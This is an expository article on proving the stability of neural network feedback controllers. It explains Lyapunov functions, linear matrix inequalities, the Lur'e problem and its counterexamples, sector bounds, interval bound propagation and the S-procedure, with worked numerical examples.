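# Certifying neural network controllers with integral quadratic constraints and the S-procedure

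## What does it mean to prove that a neural network controller is stable?

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the state of a physical system, called the plant, then computes an action and applies it. The function that turns a measured state into an action is called the policy. A classical policy is often just a matrix multiplication, which engineers know how to analyse. In recent years they have also trained neural networks as policies for vehicles, robot arms, power systems and other plants. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), Li, Zhong and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses of such policies need guarantees that testing alone cannot give. One basic guarantee is stability, which means that the controller brings the plant back to its intended operating point after a disturbance pushes it away.

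One way to prove stability combines quadratic constraints with the S-procedure, both from twentieth-century control theory. A quadratic constraint is a quadratic inequality that a component's inputs and outputs always satisfy, and an integral quadratic constraint extends this to whole signals over time. The S-procedure combines several such inequalities into a single condition that a computer can check.

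### The loop and its region of attraction

The simplest setting has a linear plant that moves in discrete time steps:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k), with u(k) = π(x(k)).

Here x(k) is the state at step k, a list of numbers such as the angle and angular speed of a pendulum. The action is u(k), the matrices A and B describe the plant, and π is the policy. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) studies this loop with a feed-forward network as π. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias, then applies a fixed scalar function, called the activation function, to each resulting number v to get an output w. Common choices are tanh and the ReLU, which is max(0, v).

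An equilibrium is a state x* at which the loop stays, so x* = A x* + B π(x*). It is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close and converge to it. Its region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to x*.

The system x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) with the single-neuron policy π(x) = −0.8 tanh(x) illustrates all three. Without control, the state grows by 20% at every step. Near zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so the controlled state shrinks to about 0.4 of its size at each step. But |tanh(x)| never exceeds 1, so the control input has magnitude at most 0.8, which is too small to offset the plant's growth once |x| exceeds about 4. The closed loop has three equilibria, at 0 and at roughly ±3.997. The origin is asymptotically stable, and its region of attraction is the open interval between the other two.

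Simulation can refute a claim of stability but cannot prove one. If the example starts at x = 4, the state moves only to about 4.01 in ten steps and appears to be at rest, though it eventually goes to infinity. A longer run would reveal this, but every run is finite, and no finite set of starting points covers a continuum. For a six-dimensional state, testing just ten starting values per coordinate takes a million runs and still leaves the points in between untested.

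A worse possibility is a hidden oscillation, as *The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) calls it. It attracts some starting states, but none very close to any equilibrium. An engineer would naturally start runs near an equilibrium, and those runs would never reach the oscillation.

### Lyapunov functions

Aleksandr Lyapunov published the standard method for avoiding this problem in about 1890. Instead of following trajectories, one looks for a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, is positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step of the loop. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves like this.

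The usual candidate is quadratic, V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix and the coordinates put the equilibrium at zero. With two state variables the curves of equal V are ellipses. Suppose that V is positive away from zero and that every step of the loop satisfies

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −ε|x(k)|²

for some fixed ε > 0. Add these inequalities up over all steps. The left side telescopes, and since V cannot fall below zero, ε times the sum of all the |x(k)|² is at most V(x(0)). A sum of infinitely many nonnegative terms can stay finite only if the terms go to zero, so the state converges. The state also never leaves the ellipse on which it started, because V never rises, and this gives the "stay close" half of the definition.

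Often V decreases only in some region around the equilibrium. One then picks c small enough that the ellipse V(x) ≤ c fits inside that region. A state that starts in the ellipse stays there, so the argument applies at every later step, and the entire ellipse belongs to the region of attraction. In the one-neuron example, V = x² decreases at every nonzero state between −3.997 and 3.997, which certifies any smaller interval around zero without computing a trajectory.

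### Linear matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

Finding P is easy when the policy is linear. The loop is then x(k+1) = M x(k) for some matrix M, and V changes by xᵀ(MᵀPM − P)x over one step. For the proof, both P and P − MᵀPM must be positive definite. A symmetric matrix F is positive definite if uᵀFu > 0 for every nonzero vector u. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), this means a > 0 and ac − b² > 0.

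If the loop's matrix M has rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5), both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the loop is stable. But squared length fails as a Lyapunov function because the state (0, 1) moves to (1, 0.5), which is longer. We can instead try V = x₁² + p x₂², with an unknown weight p on the second coordinate. With P = diag(1, p), the matrix P − MᵀPM has rows (0.75, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.75p − 1). It is positive definite exactly when 0.75(0.75p − 1) > 0.25, that is, when p > 16/9. With p = 4, the same step reduces V from 4 to 2.

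The condition on p is a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, define an LMI as the requirement that F₀ + x₁F₁ + … + xₘFₘ be positive definite, where the F's are given symmetric matrices and the x's are unknown numbers. The solutions form a convex set, meaning that if two choices of the unknowns work, so does every point on the line segment between them. A semidefinite program, or SDP, minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to an LMI. Finding how small p can be in the example is an SDP, and the answer is 16/9.

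Because an LMI is a convex constraint, an algorithm can find a solution, or determine that none exists, without getting stuck at a local optimum. Boyd and colleagues date efficient algorithms for general LMIs to 1988, when Nesterov and Nemirovskii extended interior-point methods to them.

### Proving more than one needs

With a neural network in the loop, the change in V contains π(x), so the inequality we must prove is no longer quadratic. Some researchers handle this by verifying the exact network. *Hyperlyve* (2026) splits the state space into the polyhedral regions that a ReLU network creates and checks the Lyapunov conditions inside each. The α,β-CROWN verifier that Li and colleagues describe computes guaranteed bounds on the change in V over a box of states. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the box into smaller ones, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on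 a graphics processor. The task is common enough that *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark version in which a network steers a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor.

The method of quadratic constraints deliberately keeps only a few simple facts about the network, for example that the graph of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the line w = v (a sector condition). It then tries to prove that the loop is stable when the network is replaced by any function for which those facts hold. The real network is one of these functions, so the proof covers it. This proves more than is needed, but the facts are quadratic inequalities and V is quadratic too, so the S-procedure can merge them into an LMI.

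The drawback is that a failed proof leaves open whether the real loop is stable. Suppose we use only the fact that tanh lies between the axis and the line in the one-neuron loop. The zero function also lies there, and it turns the loop into x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k), which diverges, so no proof can cover the whole class. Yet the real loop converges from every start between −3.997 and 3.997. A proof can also fail when every member of the class is stable, because there may be no quadratic V that proves it. Control theorists use the term "conservatism" for the gap between what is true of a system and what a test can prove.

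### The Lur'e problem

The idea is much older than neural network control. In 1944 Anatoly Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov, working in the Soviet Union, studied control systems that were linear apart from a single component. As Liberzon, in *Absolute Stability of Dynamical Systems (Survey)*, states the problem, the system is

dy/dt = A y + b φ(σ), with σ = cᵀy and φ(0) = 0,

where φ is a scalar function about which one knows only that 0 ≤ φ(σ)σ ≤ kσ². Its graph, in other words, lies between the horizontal axis and a line of slope k. The task is to find conditions under which every trajectory converges to zero for every such φ. The name for this property is absolute stability.

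Lur'e's contemporaries had a practical reason to analyze a whole class of functions. Liberzon points out that a component's characteristics change with use and maintenance, and that a designer can expect these changes but cannot predict them. With a neural network, the engineer knows every weight exactly but chooses to ignore most of them. The same mathematics applies in both cases. Yin and colleagues collect the inputs of all the activation functions into one vector v and their outputs into another vector w. Everything else in the loop is then linear apart from constant offsets, which drop out when one measures from the equilibrium. The result is a Lur'e system with as many scalar nonlinearities as the network has neurons.

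According to Boyd and colleagues, Lur'e's stability criteria already had the form of linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), but he and others had to solve them by hand, so they could only handle systems with two or three state variables. In the early 1980s Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii reduced the Lur'e problem with several nonlinearities to a convex optimisation problem and solved it by computer.

### Why checking every constant gain is not enough

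The class in the Lur'e problem contains the linear functions φ(σ) = hσ with h between 0 and k. For each constant gain h, the loop is linear and its eigenvalues determine whether it is stable. If stability for every such h implied stability for the whole class, most of this machinery would be unnecessary.

In 1877 Ivan Vyshnegradsky analysed the Watt governor, a speed regulator for steam engines, using a linear approximation. He conjectured that the conditions he found would make the engine settle from any starting state, and Andronov and Maier later proved him right for his model. Kuznetsov and colleagues recount that Mark Aizerman learned of this proof at Andronov's seminar in Moscow, and that in 1949 he asked whether the same holds for Lur'e systems in general. The claim that it does became known as Aizerman's conjecture.

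The conjecture is false. Krasovsky published a counterexample with two state variables in 1952, in which some solutions grow without bound, and Pliss constructed one with three in 1956. In 1957, Rudolf Kalman proposed a narrower version, which also requires the slope of φ to stay within the range of stable gains at every point. Fitts proposed counterexamples with four state variables in 1966. Barabanov later found mistakes in them, built others, and proved that Kalman's version holds for systems of up to three state variables.

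That last result is for continuous time. Digital controllers act in discrete steps, where things are worse: Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen (2015), in *Second-order counterexamples to the discrete-time Kalman conjecture*, show that two state variables are enough for failure. One of their examples is short enough to check with a pocket calculator:

y(k+1) = 1.8 y(k) − 0.81 y(k−1) − 2.1 sat(y(k)),

where sat leaves numbers between −1 and 1 alone and clips all others to ±1. Replace the last term by a constant gain, −h y(k), and the loop is stable for every h from 0 up to, but not including, 3.61. The slope of 2.1 sat is either 2.1 or 0, comfortably inside that range. Now start with the values 1.276 and 1.032. The next value is 1.8 × 1.032 − 0.81 × 1.276 − 2.1 = −1.276, and the one after it is −1.032. Two steps later the loop is back where it began, and it repeats this four-step cycle forever.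 Starts close to the cycle are drawn into it, while starts close to zero decay to zero. An engineer who tested every constant gain and then ran simulations from small disturbances would pronounce this loop stable.

The cycle persists because the gain changes from step to step. At y = 1.276 the clipped term acts like a constant gain of 2.1/1.276, or about 1.65, and at y = 1.032 it acts like a gain of about 2.03. If either gain were held constant, the state would shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step in the long run. But the cycle alternates between them, and the product of the two corresponding matrices has an eigenvalue of −1, so every two steps the state changes sign and keeps its magnitude. *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (2020) gives a general procedure for building a destabilising nonlinearity for any plant that meets a certain phase condition.

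The same failure can occur without clipping. Citro, Petrillo and Sornette (2026), in *Chaos without Local Spectral Instability in a Kicked Oscillator*, analyse a damped oscillator that receives periodic kicks, a Lur'e system with two state variables and a smooth, sinusoidal nonlinearity. The system is stable when any constant gain in the relevant range replaces the nonlinearity. But in simulations of the original system from a grid of starting states, only 44.6% of runs reached the one stable fixed point, while 36.9% ended in chaotic motion and the rest settled into periodic cycles.

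Citro and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from the matrices that describe how a small deviation changes at each step of a chaotic run. Each matrix is stable on its own, but multiplied in the order in which they occurred, they make deviations grow by about 11% per step. Sorting the same matrices so that similar ones were next to each other made deviations shrink by about 5% per step instead.

A single Lyapunov function that decreases for every admissible gain removes the problem, because the order of the gains then doesn't matter. At the damping value that Citro and colleagues mostly use, the kicked oscillator has such a function as long as the magnitude of the kick's slope stays below 0.1, and the function proves convergence for any smooth kick within that limit. Beyond 0.1, some orderings amplify deviations, so no common function can exist. But Citro and colleagues' simulations with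 the actual sinusoidal kick showed only convergence to a fixed point until the slope limit reached about 0.36.

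## How is a network shown to lie in a known class of nonlinearities?

A neural network alternates weight matrices with layers of activation functions, whereas a Lur'e system keeps its linear and nonlinear parts separate. The analysis therefore starts by rearranging the network to group all the activations together. Only the activations then need a description, and because each is a function of a single number, it can be described by two straight lines that bound its graph.

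### Separating the weights from the activations

Take a policy with two hidden layers, which computes

v₁ = W₁x + b₁, w₁ = φ(v₁)

v₂ = W₂w₁ + b₂, w₂ = φ(v₂)

u = W₃w₂ + b₃.

The W's are weight matrices, the b's are biases, and φ acts on each entry of a vector separately. In the stacked vectors of Yin and colleagues, v holds v₁ and v₂, and w holds w₁ and w₂. A single matrix N then contains all the weights and biases. It multiplies the column (x, w₁, w₂, 1) and returns (u, v₁, v₂):

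| | x | w₁ | w₂ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | W₃ | b₃ |
| v₁ | W₁ | 0 | 0 | b₁ |
| v₂ | 0 | W₂ | 0 | b₂ |

The bottom row, for instance, is v₂ = W₂w₁ + b₂. The one remaining equation is w = φ(v). This rewriting is exact, and the analysis becomes approximate only later, when an inequality replaces w = φ(v).

The stacked form always has exactly one solution, even though v depends on w and w depends on v. Its zeros make each layer depend only on earlier ones, so the equations can be solved by substituting layer by layer. Shah and Cortés (2025) point this out in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, which uses the same form for networks that model the plant instead of controlling it.

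The example used below is a small policy with two state variables, three tanh neurons called a, b and c, and no biases. Neuron a receives x₁, neuron b receives x₂, and neuron c receives 2w_a − w_b. The action is u = −w_c. For this policy, N maps (x₁, x₂, w_a, w_b, w_c) to (u, v_a, v_b, v_c), and its rows are (0, 0, 0, 0, −1), (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −1, 0).

Robust control had long used quadratic constraints to describe components that are hard to analyze. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas applied them to feed-forward networks. They studied a network without a plant and sought to prove that every output is safe for a given set of inputs, for example that no small change to an image alters its label. To do this, they replaced the activation functions with the inequalities that those functions impose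 on v and w. They extended the method to random inputs in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019), and listed closed-loop stability among its further uses. Yin and colleagues used it to analyze closed-loop stability a year later.

### The sector inequality

A scalar function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0 for every v.

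The product is nonnegative when both factors have the same sign, so the graph of φ must lie between the lines αv and βv. In *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021) write the condition as a ratio, with φ(v)/v between α and β whenever v is not zero. We can therefore think of a neuron as an amplifier whose gain lies in [α, β]. The inequality allows the gain to change at every step, so the sector includes the alternating gains that produced the four-step cycle in the Kalman counterexample.

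Both tanh and ReLU lie in the sector [0, 1]. The gain of tanh takes every value in (0, 1], while the gain of ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the ReLU's graph lies entirely on the sector's boundary. ReLU-specific constraints, such as those in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026), use this property.

Writing w for φ(v) and multiplying out the sector inequality gives

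−αβv² + (α + β)vw − w² ≥ 0.

This is the static quadratic constraint for one activation, where "static" means that it relates v and w at the same instant. Most papers double it and write it as (v, w)ᵀM(v, w) ≥ 0, where M is the symmetric matrix with rows (−2αβ, α + β) and (α + β, −2). For the sector [0, 1], the constraint reduces to w(v − w) ≥ 0.

A network with n neurons gives n of these inequalities. Keeping only their sum loses information. Suppose two tanh neurons both have input 1, and their proposed outputs are 1.2 and 0.5. The first output is impossible, and its inequality fails because 1.2 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.24. The second neuron contributes 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so the sum is 0.01 and the impossible pair satisfies the summed inequality. Yin and colleagues avoid this by giving each neuron's inequality its own adjustable nonnegative weight.

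### Slope restrictions

The sector condition compares each point of the graph with the origin. A slope restriction compares every two points with each other. The function φ is slope-restricted in [α, β] if, for every v and v′ that differ,

α ≤ (φ(v) − φ(v′)) / (v − v′) ≤ β.

The slope restriction also becomes a quadratic inequality when multiplied out. When φ(0) = 0, it implies the sector condition, as setting v′ = 0 shows. The converse is false, since v sin²(v) lies in the sector [0, 1] but has a slope of about −1.86 at v = 3π/4.

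Fazlyab and colleagues observe that all the commonly used activation functions are gradients of convex functions, and derive the functions' slope restrictions from this property. For a function of one variable, this restriction means that the function never decreases and its derivative has an upper limit. Both tanh and ReLU have slopes in [0, 1].

The slope restriction's extra strength matters when two neurons share the same activation function. Suppose both have input 1, and their outputs are 0.9 and 0.2. Each output is consistent with the sector [0, 1], but one function cannot return two values for the same input. Applying the slope restriction across the two neurons rules this out. Fazlyab and colleagues write such an inequality for every pair of neurons and report that this makes the analysis considerably less conservative, especially for deep networks.

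### What biases change

The sector's two lines meet at the origin, which suits a neuron whose input is zero when the loop is at its equilibrium. With biases, the equilibrium input v* is usually nonzero. Even without biases, no sector contains the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), because its value at zero is ½ and so its graph does not pass through the origin.

The remedy is to move the corner of the sector to the equilibrium. One finds the equilibrium state x*, runs it through the network once, and records the input v* and output φ(v*) of each neuron. With Δv = v − v* and Δw = φ(v) − φ(v*), the offset sector condition is

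(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0.

Any slope-restricted function satisfies this with its slope bounds, for any v*. Subtracting the equilibrium equations from the network's equations also removes the last column of N, because the biases cancel.

Pauli and colleagues explain that inequalities comparing one neuron with another can no longer be used after the shift. Each neuron has its own v*, so the neurons no longer share one activation function in the shifted coordinates.

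Many control papers avoid the issue by leaving out biases. Yin and colleagues fixed them at zero while training a policy for an inverted pendulum, so that the upright position would be an equilibrium. This restricts the policy. A tanh network without biases is an odd function, π(−x) = −π(x), so negating the state negates the action. That is harmless for a symmetric pendulum but less so for a plant that behaves differently in opposite directions. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the state by any positive factor scales the action by the same factor. With a linear plant, the closed loop then behaves the same way at every scale, so if it converges from all small disturbances, it converges from every initial state.

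### Local sectors

The global sector [0, 1] cannot certify stability for a plant that is unstable without control, because it contains the zero function, which amounts to no control. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications* (2025) describes global sectors as too conservative and, like Yin and colleagues, uses local sectors, whose conditions need to hold only while v stays in a stated interval.

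The ratio tanh(v)/v falls as v moves away from zero in either direction, so on an interval [−v̄, v̄] it is smallest at the ends. On that interval, tanh therefore satisfies the local sector [tanh(v̄)/v̄, 1]. For v̄ = 1, this sector is [0.762, 1].

The one-neuron loop x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − 0.8 tanh(x(k)) shows how much local sectors can help. If the neuron has gain h, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.8h, so the state shrinks when 0.25 < h ≤ 1. The lower limit tanh(v̄)/v̄ is above 0.25 when v̄ is below 3.997, so local sectors certify every interval [−v̄, v̄] with v̄ below that value. The analysis is rarely this simple for loops with more states and neurons.

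Around a nonzero equilibrium, the same reasoning applies to chords drawn from the point (v*, φ(v*)). For tanh, Yin and colleagues set α to the smaller of the slopes of the two chords to the ends of the interval and β to 1, but note that β can be lowered further. With v* = 1 and v between 0 and 2, the chord slopes range from 0.202 to 0.762, and these are the bounds of the tightest sector. The tightest sectors for several common cases are listed below.

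| Activation | v* | Any v | v within 1 of v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0 | [0, 1] | [0.762, 1] |
| tanh | 1 | [0, 0.816] | [0.202, 0.762] |
| sigmoid | 0 | [0, 0.25] | [0.231, 0.25] |
| ReLU | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU | 0.5 | [0, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| ReLU | 1 | [0, 1] | [1, 1] |
| leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 below zero | 0 | [0.1, 1] | [0.1, 1] |

For a ReLU with v* = 0, shrinking the interval does not tighten the sector, because the kink is at the equilibrium and the gain is always 1 on one side and 0 on the other. If the interval lies entirely on one side of the kink, the neuron is linear and its sector collapses to a single line. Fazlyab and colleagues call such neurons always active or always inactive. If the interval crosses the kink but the equilibrium lies off it, a formula by Pauli and colleagues gives a narrower sector, such as [0.5, 1]. Biases complicate the bookkeeping for every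 network, but they also make local information useful for ReLU networks.

### Interval bound propagation

A local sector needs an interval for each neuron. A user can reasonably choose only the first layer's intervals, and those of the deeper layers follow from the weights. The usual way to compute them is interval bound propagation, which comes from interval arithmetic. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used it in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* to train image classifiers with provable resistance to small changes in the pixels. For a policy, it works as follows.

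1. Choose an interval for the input of each first-layer neuron, containing its equilibrium value.
2. Apply φ to both ends of each interval. Because φ never decreases, the neuron's output must lie between the two results.
3. Write the output intervals of the layer as a vector of centres c and a vector of radii r. The inputs to the next layer then have centres Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its magnitude.
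4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last hidden layer, then read off each neuron's local sector from its interval.

Step 3 finds the worst case for a weighted sum. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper bound and every input with a negative weight is at its lower bound, and using |W| adds up exactly those contributions.

In the three-neuron policy, if the inputs to a and b lie within ±1, their outputs lie within ±tanh(1), or about ±0.762. Neuron c weights these outputs by 2 and −1, so its input lies within ±(2 + 1) × tanh(1), or about ±2.285. Since tanh(2.285)/2.285 is about 0.429, the local sector widens from [0.762, 1] in the first layer to [0.429, 1] in the second.

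Wide layers make this worse. A second-layer neuron that receives 32 such outputs with weights of magnitude 1 has an input range of ±24.4 and a local sector of [0.041, 1], which is barely better than the global one. Tanh limits this effect because its outputs never exceed 1 in magnitude, a bound that ReLU lacks. Neuron c's input therefore stays within ±3 for every state, so c satisfies the sector [0.332, 1] unconditionally.

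Interval propagation takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network, according to Gowal and colleagues. Its bounds can be loose because it treats the neurons of a layer as if they could take their extreme values independently. In the three-neuron policy they can, and the state (1, −1) brings neuron c's input to exactly 2.285. But if neuron b received x₁ instead of x₂, w_a and w_b would always be equal. Neuron c's input would then be 2w_a − w_a = w_a, which stays within ±0.762, and the correct local sector would be [0.843, 1]. Interval propagation would still return ±2.285 and [0.429, 1], because it tracks the range of each neuron but not the relation between them.

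*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the intervals admit combinations of neuron values that the network cannot produce jointly. This is normal for control policies. For example, the pendulum policy of Yin and colleagues has two state variables and 32 neurons in its first layer, so the inputs to those neurons always lie on a two-dimensional plane. The propagated intervals nevertheless include every corner of a 32-dimensional box.

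Tighter bounds than plain intervals take more computation. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* solves semidefinite programs one layer at a time and intersects the results with the plain intervals, so each improvement carries over to the next layer. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) lists other options: carrying linear bounding functions or geometric sets such as zonotopes through the network instead of plain numbers, or using polynomial approximations, which are tighter still but take more computation. How loose the plain intervals are also depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues found that they can be very loose for an arbitrary network but become tight when the network is trained to keep them small.

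### Membership holds only inside the intervals

Each neuron is guaranteed to satisfy its sector inequality only while its input stays in its interval. Neuron a has the local sector [0.762, 1] for inputs within ±1. At an input of 2 its output is 0.964, and the sector product is (0.964 − 1.523)(2 − 0.964), or about −0.58, which violates the inequality. Any stability proof that relied on the inequality at that moment would be invalid.

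Only the first-layer intervals need to be checked, because if every first-layer input is in its interval, the propagation guarantees that the inputs to later layers are in theirs. Since v₁ = W₁x + b₁, each first-layer interval requires the state x to lie in the strip between two parallel planes. For the three-neuron policy, the strips intersect in the square where |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1. A state that starts in this square could leave it on the next step, so the stability proof has to show that the state never leaves. It does so by fitting a Lyapunov ellipse inside the square.

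Narrowing the first-layer intervals tightens every sector in the network, which makes a proof easier to find, but it also confines any certified region to a smaller set of states. For the pendulum policy, Yin and colleagues used ±0.1. This gives a first-layer sector of [0.997, 1], so the first layer is very nearly linear on that interval.

### How recent work bounds the activations

The method has changed little since 2020. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to networks that control wind turbines to support the frequency of a small power grid. The paper builds the matrix N without biases and assumes a local sector for each activation. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues, 2025) treats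 an unstable reaction–diffusion process that a network controls from one end. It keeps the biases in N and starts the interval propagation from a box of states instead of a box of first-layer inputs.

Biazetto and colleagues then change variables so that every neuron has the same sector, [−1, 1]. They split each output into a fixed gain, taken from the middle of the neuron's original sector, and an error term. For neuron c in the example, the sector [0.429, 1] becomes w = 0.714v + 0.286z, where z is known only to satisfy |z| ≤ |v|. The fixed gain moves into the linear part of the loop. This change of variables leaves the description of the neuron exactly as tight as before, but it helps during training, when the weights and hence the sectors keep changing.

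In *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, Montazeri and Siami (2025) use interval propagation to bound the neurons, then combine these bounds into a single sector for the entire network, with matrices in place of the slopes α and β. Their stability test applies to plants whose states never become negative, and on their examples it ran orders of magnitude faster than a semidefinite program with one constraint per neuron. The single sector is cruder for neurons whose input can have either sign, because there they use only |tanh(v)| ≤ |v|, which admits negative gains that the ordinary sector [0, 1] excludes. Another option is to bound the gradients of the whole policy, which needs no access to individual neurons.

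Other recent work uses interval bounds without sector bounds. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), interval propagation determines which ReLU neurons are always active or always inactive over a small cell of states. Those neurons become linear equations, and each remaining neuron gets a binary variable, which encodes its ReLU exactly. But each binary variable can double the number of cases a solver has to consider. Fazlyab and colleagues used quadratic constraints partly because such exact methods scale exponentially with network size in the worst case. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) combines the two approaches. It describes the uncertainty in the loop with quadratic constraints, and the α,β-CROWN verifier can check the resulting conditions over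 a bounded set of states.

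## How do nonnegative multipliers turn sector conditions into one matrix inequality?

Once every neuron has a sector, we can prove stability without referring to tanh or ReLU by showing that V decreases at every nonzero pair (x, w) that satisfies all the sector inequalities. The change in V and the sector inequalities are all quadratic in (x, w), so we must decide whether one quadratic inequality follows from several others. This is hard in general. Pólik and Terlaky (2007) note in *A Survey of the S-Lemma* that solving a general system of quadratic inequalities can take an exponential amount of work. The S-procedure instead tests a stronger condition, which is an LMI.

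### The S-procedure

Let q₀, q₁, …, qₘ be quadratic functions of a vector z. We want to prove that q₀(z) ≥ 0 at every z where q₁(z), …, qₘ(z) are all nonnegative. The S-procedure looks for numbers λ₁, …, λₘ ≥ 0, called multipliers, such that

q₀(z) − λ₁q₁(z) − … − λₘqₘ(z) ≥ 0 for every z.

If there are nonnegative multipliers λ₁, …, λₘ such that q₀ ≥ λ₁q₁ + … + λₘqₘ at every point, then q₀ is nonnegative wherever q₁, …, qₘ are all nonnegative, because every term λᵢqᵢ is nonnegative there.

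The original claim concerns only the points where the constraints hold, and that region can have an awkward shape. The new condition concerns all z, so it is easy to check, because a quadratic form is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite (the definition of positive definite with ≥ in place of >). Hauser explains in *The S-Procedure via Dual Cone Calculus* that, for a single constraint, one matrix inequality with one extra unknown replaces infinitely many inequalities, one for each point of the region, and none of the functions has to be convex.

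The multipliers must be nonnegative. Suppose q₁ = z₁² − z₂² and q₀ = −q₁. With λ = −1, the combination q₀ − λq₁ is zero everywhere, so it passes the test. But q₀ is negative wherever q₁ is positive, so q₁ ≥ 0 does not imply q₀ ≥ 0. The test fails here because a negative λ makes λq₁ negative wherever q₁ is positive, and q₀ ≥ λq₁ then allows q₀ to be negative too. If the constraint is an equation, q₁ = 0, the multiplier can be any real number because λq₁ is always zero.

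### The one-neuron loop

For a stability proof, q₀ is V(x) − V(x⁺), the amount by which V falls in one step, where x⁺ is the next state. Each neuron has one qᵢ. With the signs reversed, the change in V plus the weighted sector terms must be negative for every nonzero (x, w), so the matrix representing this sum must be negative definite.

The loop x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8 tanh(x) needs only two variables, x and w = tanh(x). With V = x², one step changes V by

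(1.2x − 0.8w)² − x² = 0.44x² − 1.92xw + 0.64w².

The matrix of this quadratic form has rows (0.44, −0.96) and (−0.96, 0.64). It is not negative definite because we have not yet included a constraint relating w to x.

The global sector [0, 1] contributes the term 2λw(x − w), whose matrix has rows (0, λ) and (λ, −2λ). The top-left entry of the sum is therefore 0.44 for every λ. A negative definite matrix has only negative diagonal entries, so the test fails. Rescaling V doesn't help, because it only multiplies 0.44 by a positive number. The failure is correct, because the sector allows w = 0, and V then grows by 0.44x².

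On the interval |x| ≤ 1, tanh satisfies the local sector [α, 1] with α = 0.762. The term to add is now 2λ(w − αx)(x − w), and its matrix has rows (−2αλ, (1 + α)λ) and ((1 + α)λ, −2λ). Because α is positive, λ can now pull the top-left entry below zero. With λ = 0.6, the sum has rows

(−0.474, 0.097) and (0.097, −0.56).

Both diagonal entries are negative and the determinant is positive (about 0.256), so the matrix is negative definite. V therefore decreases at every nonzero state with |x| ≤ 1. Since V = x², a state in this interval stays there, so the local sector remains valid at the next step. Any λ between about 0.43 and 26.4 makes the matrix negative definite.

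Wider intervals have a smaller α, and we can calculate exactly when the test stops working. The determinant of the combined matrix is

−(1 − α)²λ² + (1.04 + 0.64α)λ − 0.64.

As a function of λ, this is a downward parabola. It is positive for some λ exactly when 1.04 + 0.64α > 1.6(1 − α), which simplifies to α > 0.25. The diagonal entries are negative at the parabola's peak, so they add no further condition. This is the same bound that followed directly from the neuron's gain in the previous section. The test therefore certifies every interval [−v̄, v̄] that excludes the other equilibria at ±3.997, and no valid method could certify an interval that contains them.

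### The inequality for a whole network

With more neurons the calculation is the same, but matrices do the bookkeeping. With the equilibrium at zero, the biases drop out and the matrix N maps (x, w) to (u, v). Call its four blocks N_ux, N_uw, N_vx and N_vw, so that u = N_ux x + N_uw w and v = N_vx x + N_vw w. Two matrices then rewrite everything in terms of x and w:

- R₁, with block rows (I, 0) and (N_ux, N_uw), turns (x, w) into (x, u).
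- R₂, with block rows (N_vx, N_vw) and (0, I), turns (x, w) into (v, w).

The change in V is (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) − xᵀPx. This is a quadratic form in (x, u) whose matrix Q(P) has block rows (AᵀPA − P, AᵀPB) and (BᵀPA, BᵀPB).

For the sectors, put the lower slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D_α, the upper slopes on the diagonal of D_β, and the multipliers on the diagonal of Λ. The weighted sum of all the sector terms is then a quadratic form in (v, w). Its matrix S(λ) has block rows (−2D_αD_βΛ, (D_α + D_β)Λ) and ((D_α + D_β)Λ, −2Λ). The test is to find a positive definite P and nonnegative λ's such that

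R₁ᵀQ(P)R₁ + R₂ᵀS(λ)R₂ is negative definite.

If they exist, multiplying this matrix by (x, w) on both sides gives a negative number. This number is the sum of the change in V and the sector part, which is nonnegative, so the change in V must be negative. Negative definiteness also gives the margin ε|x|² that the convergence argument needs. For local sectors, the full theorem for multilayer networks adds a condition that keeps every neuron's input in its interval.

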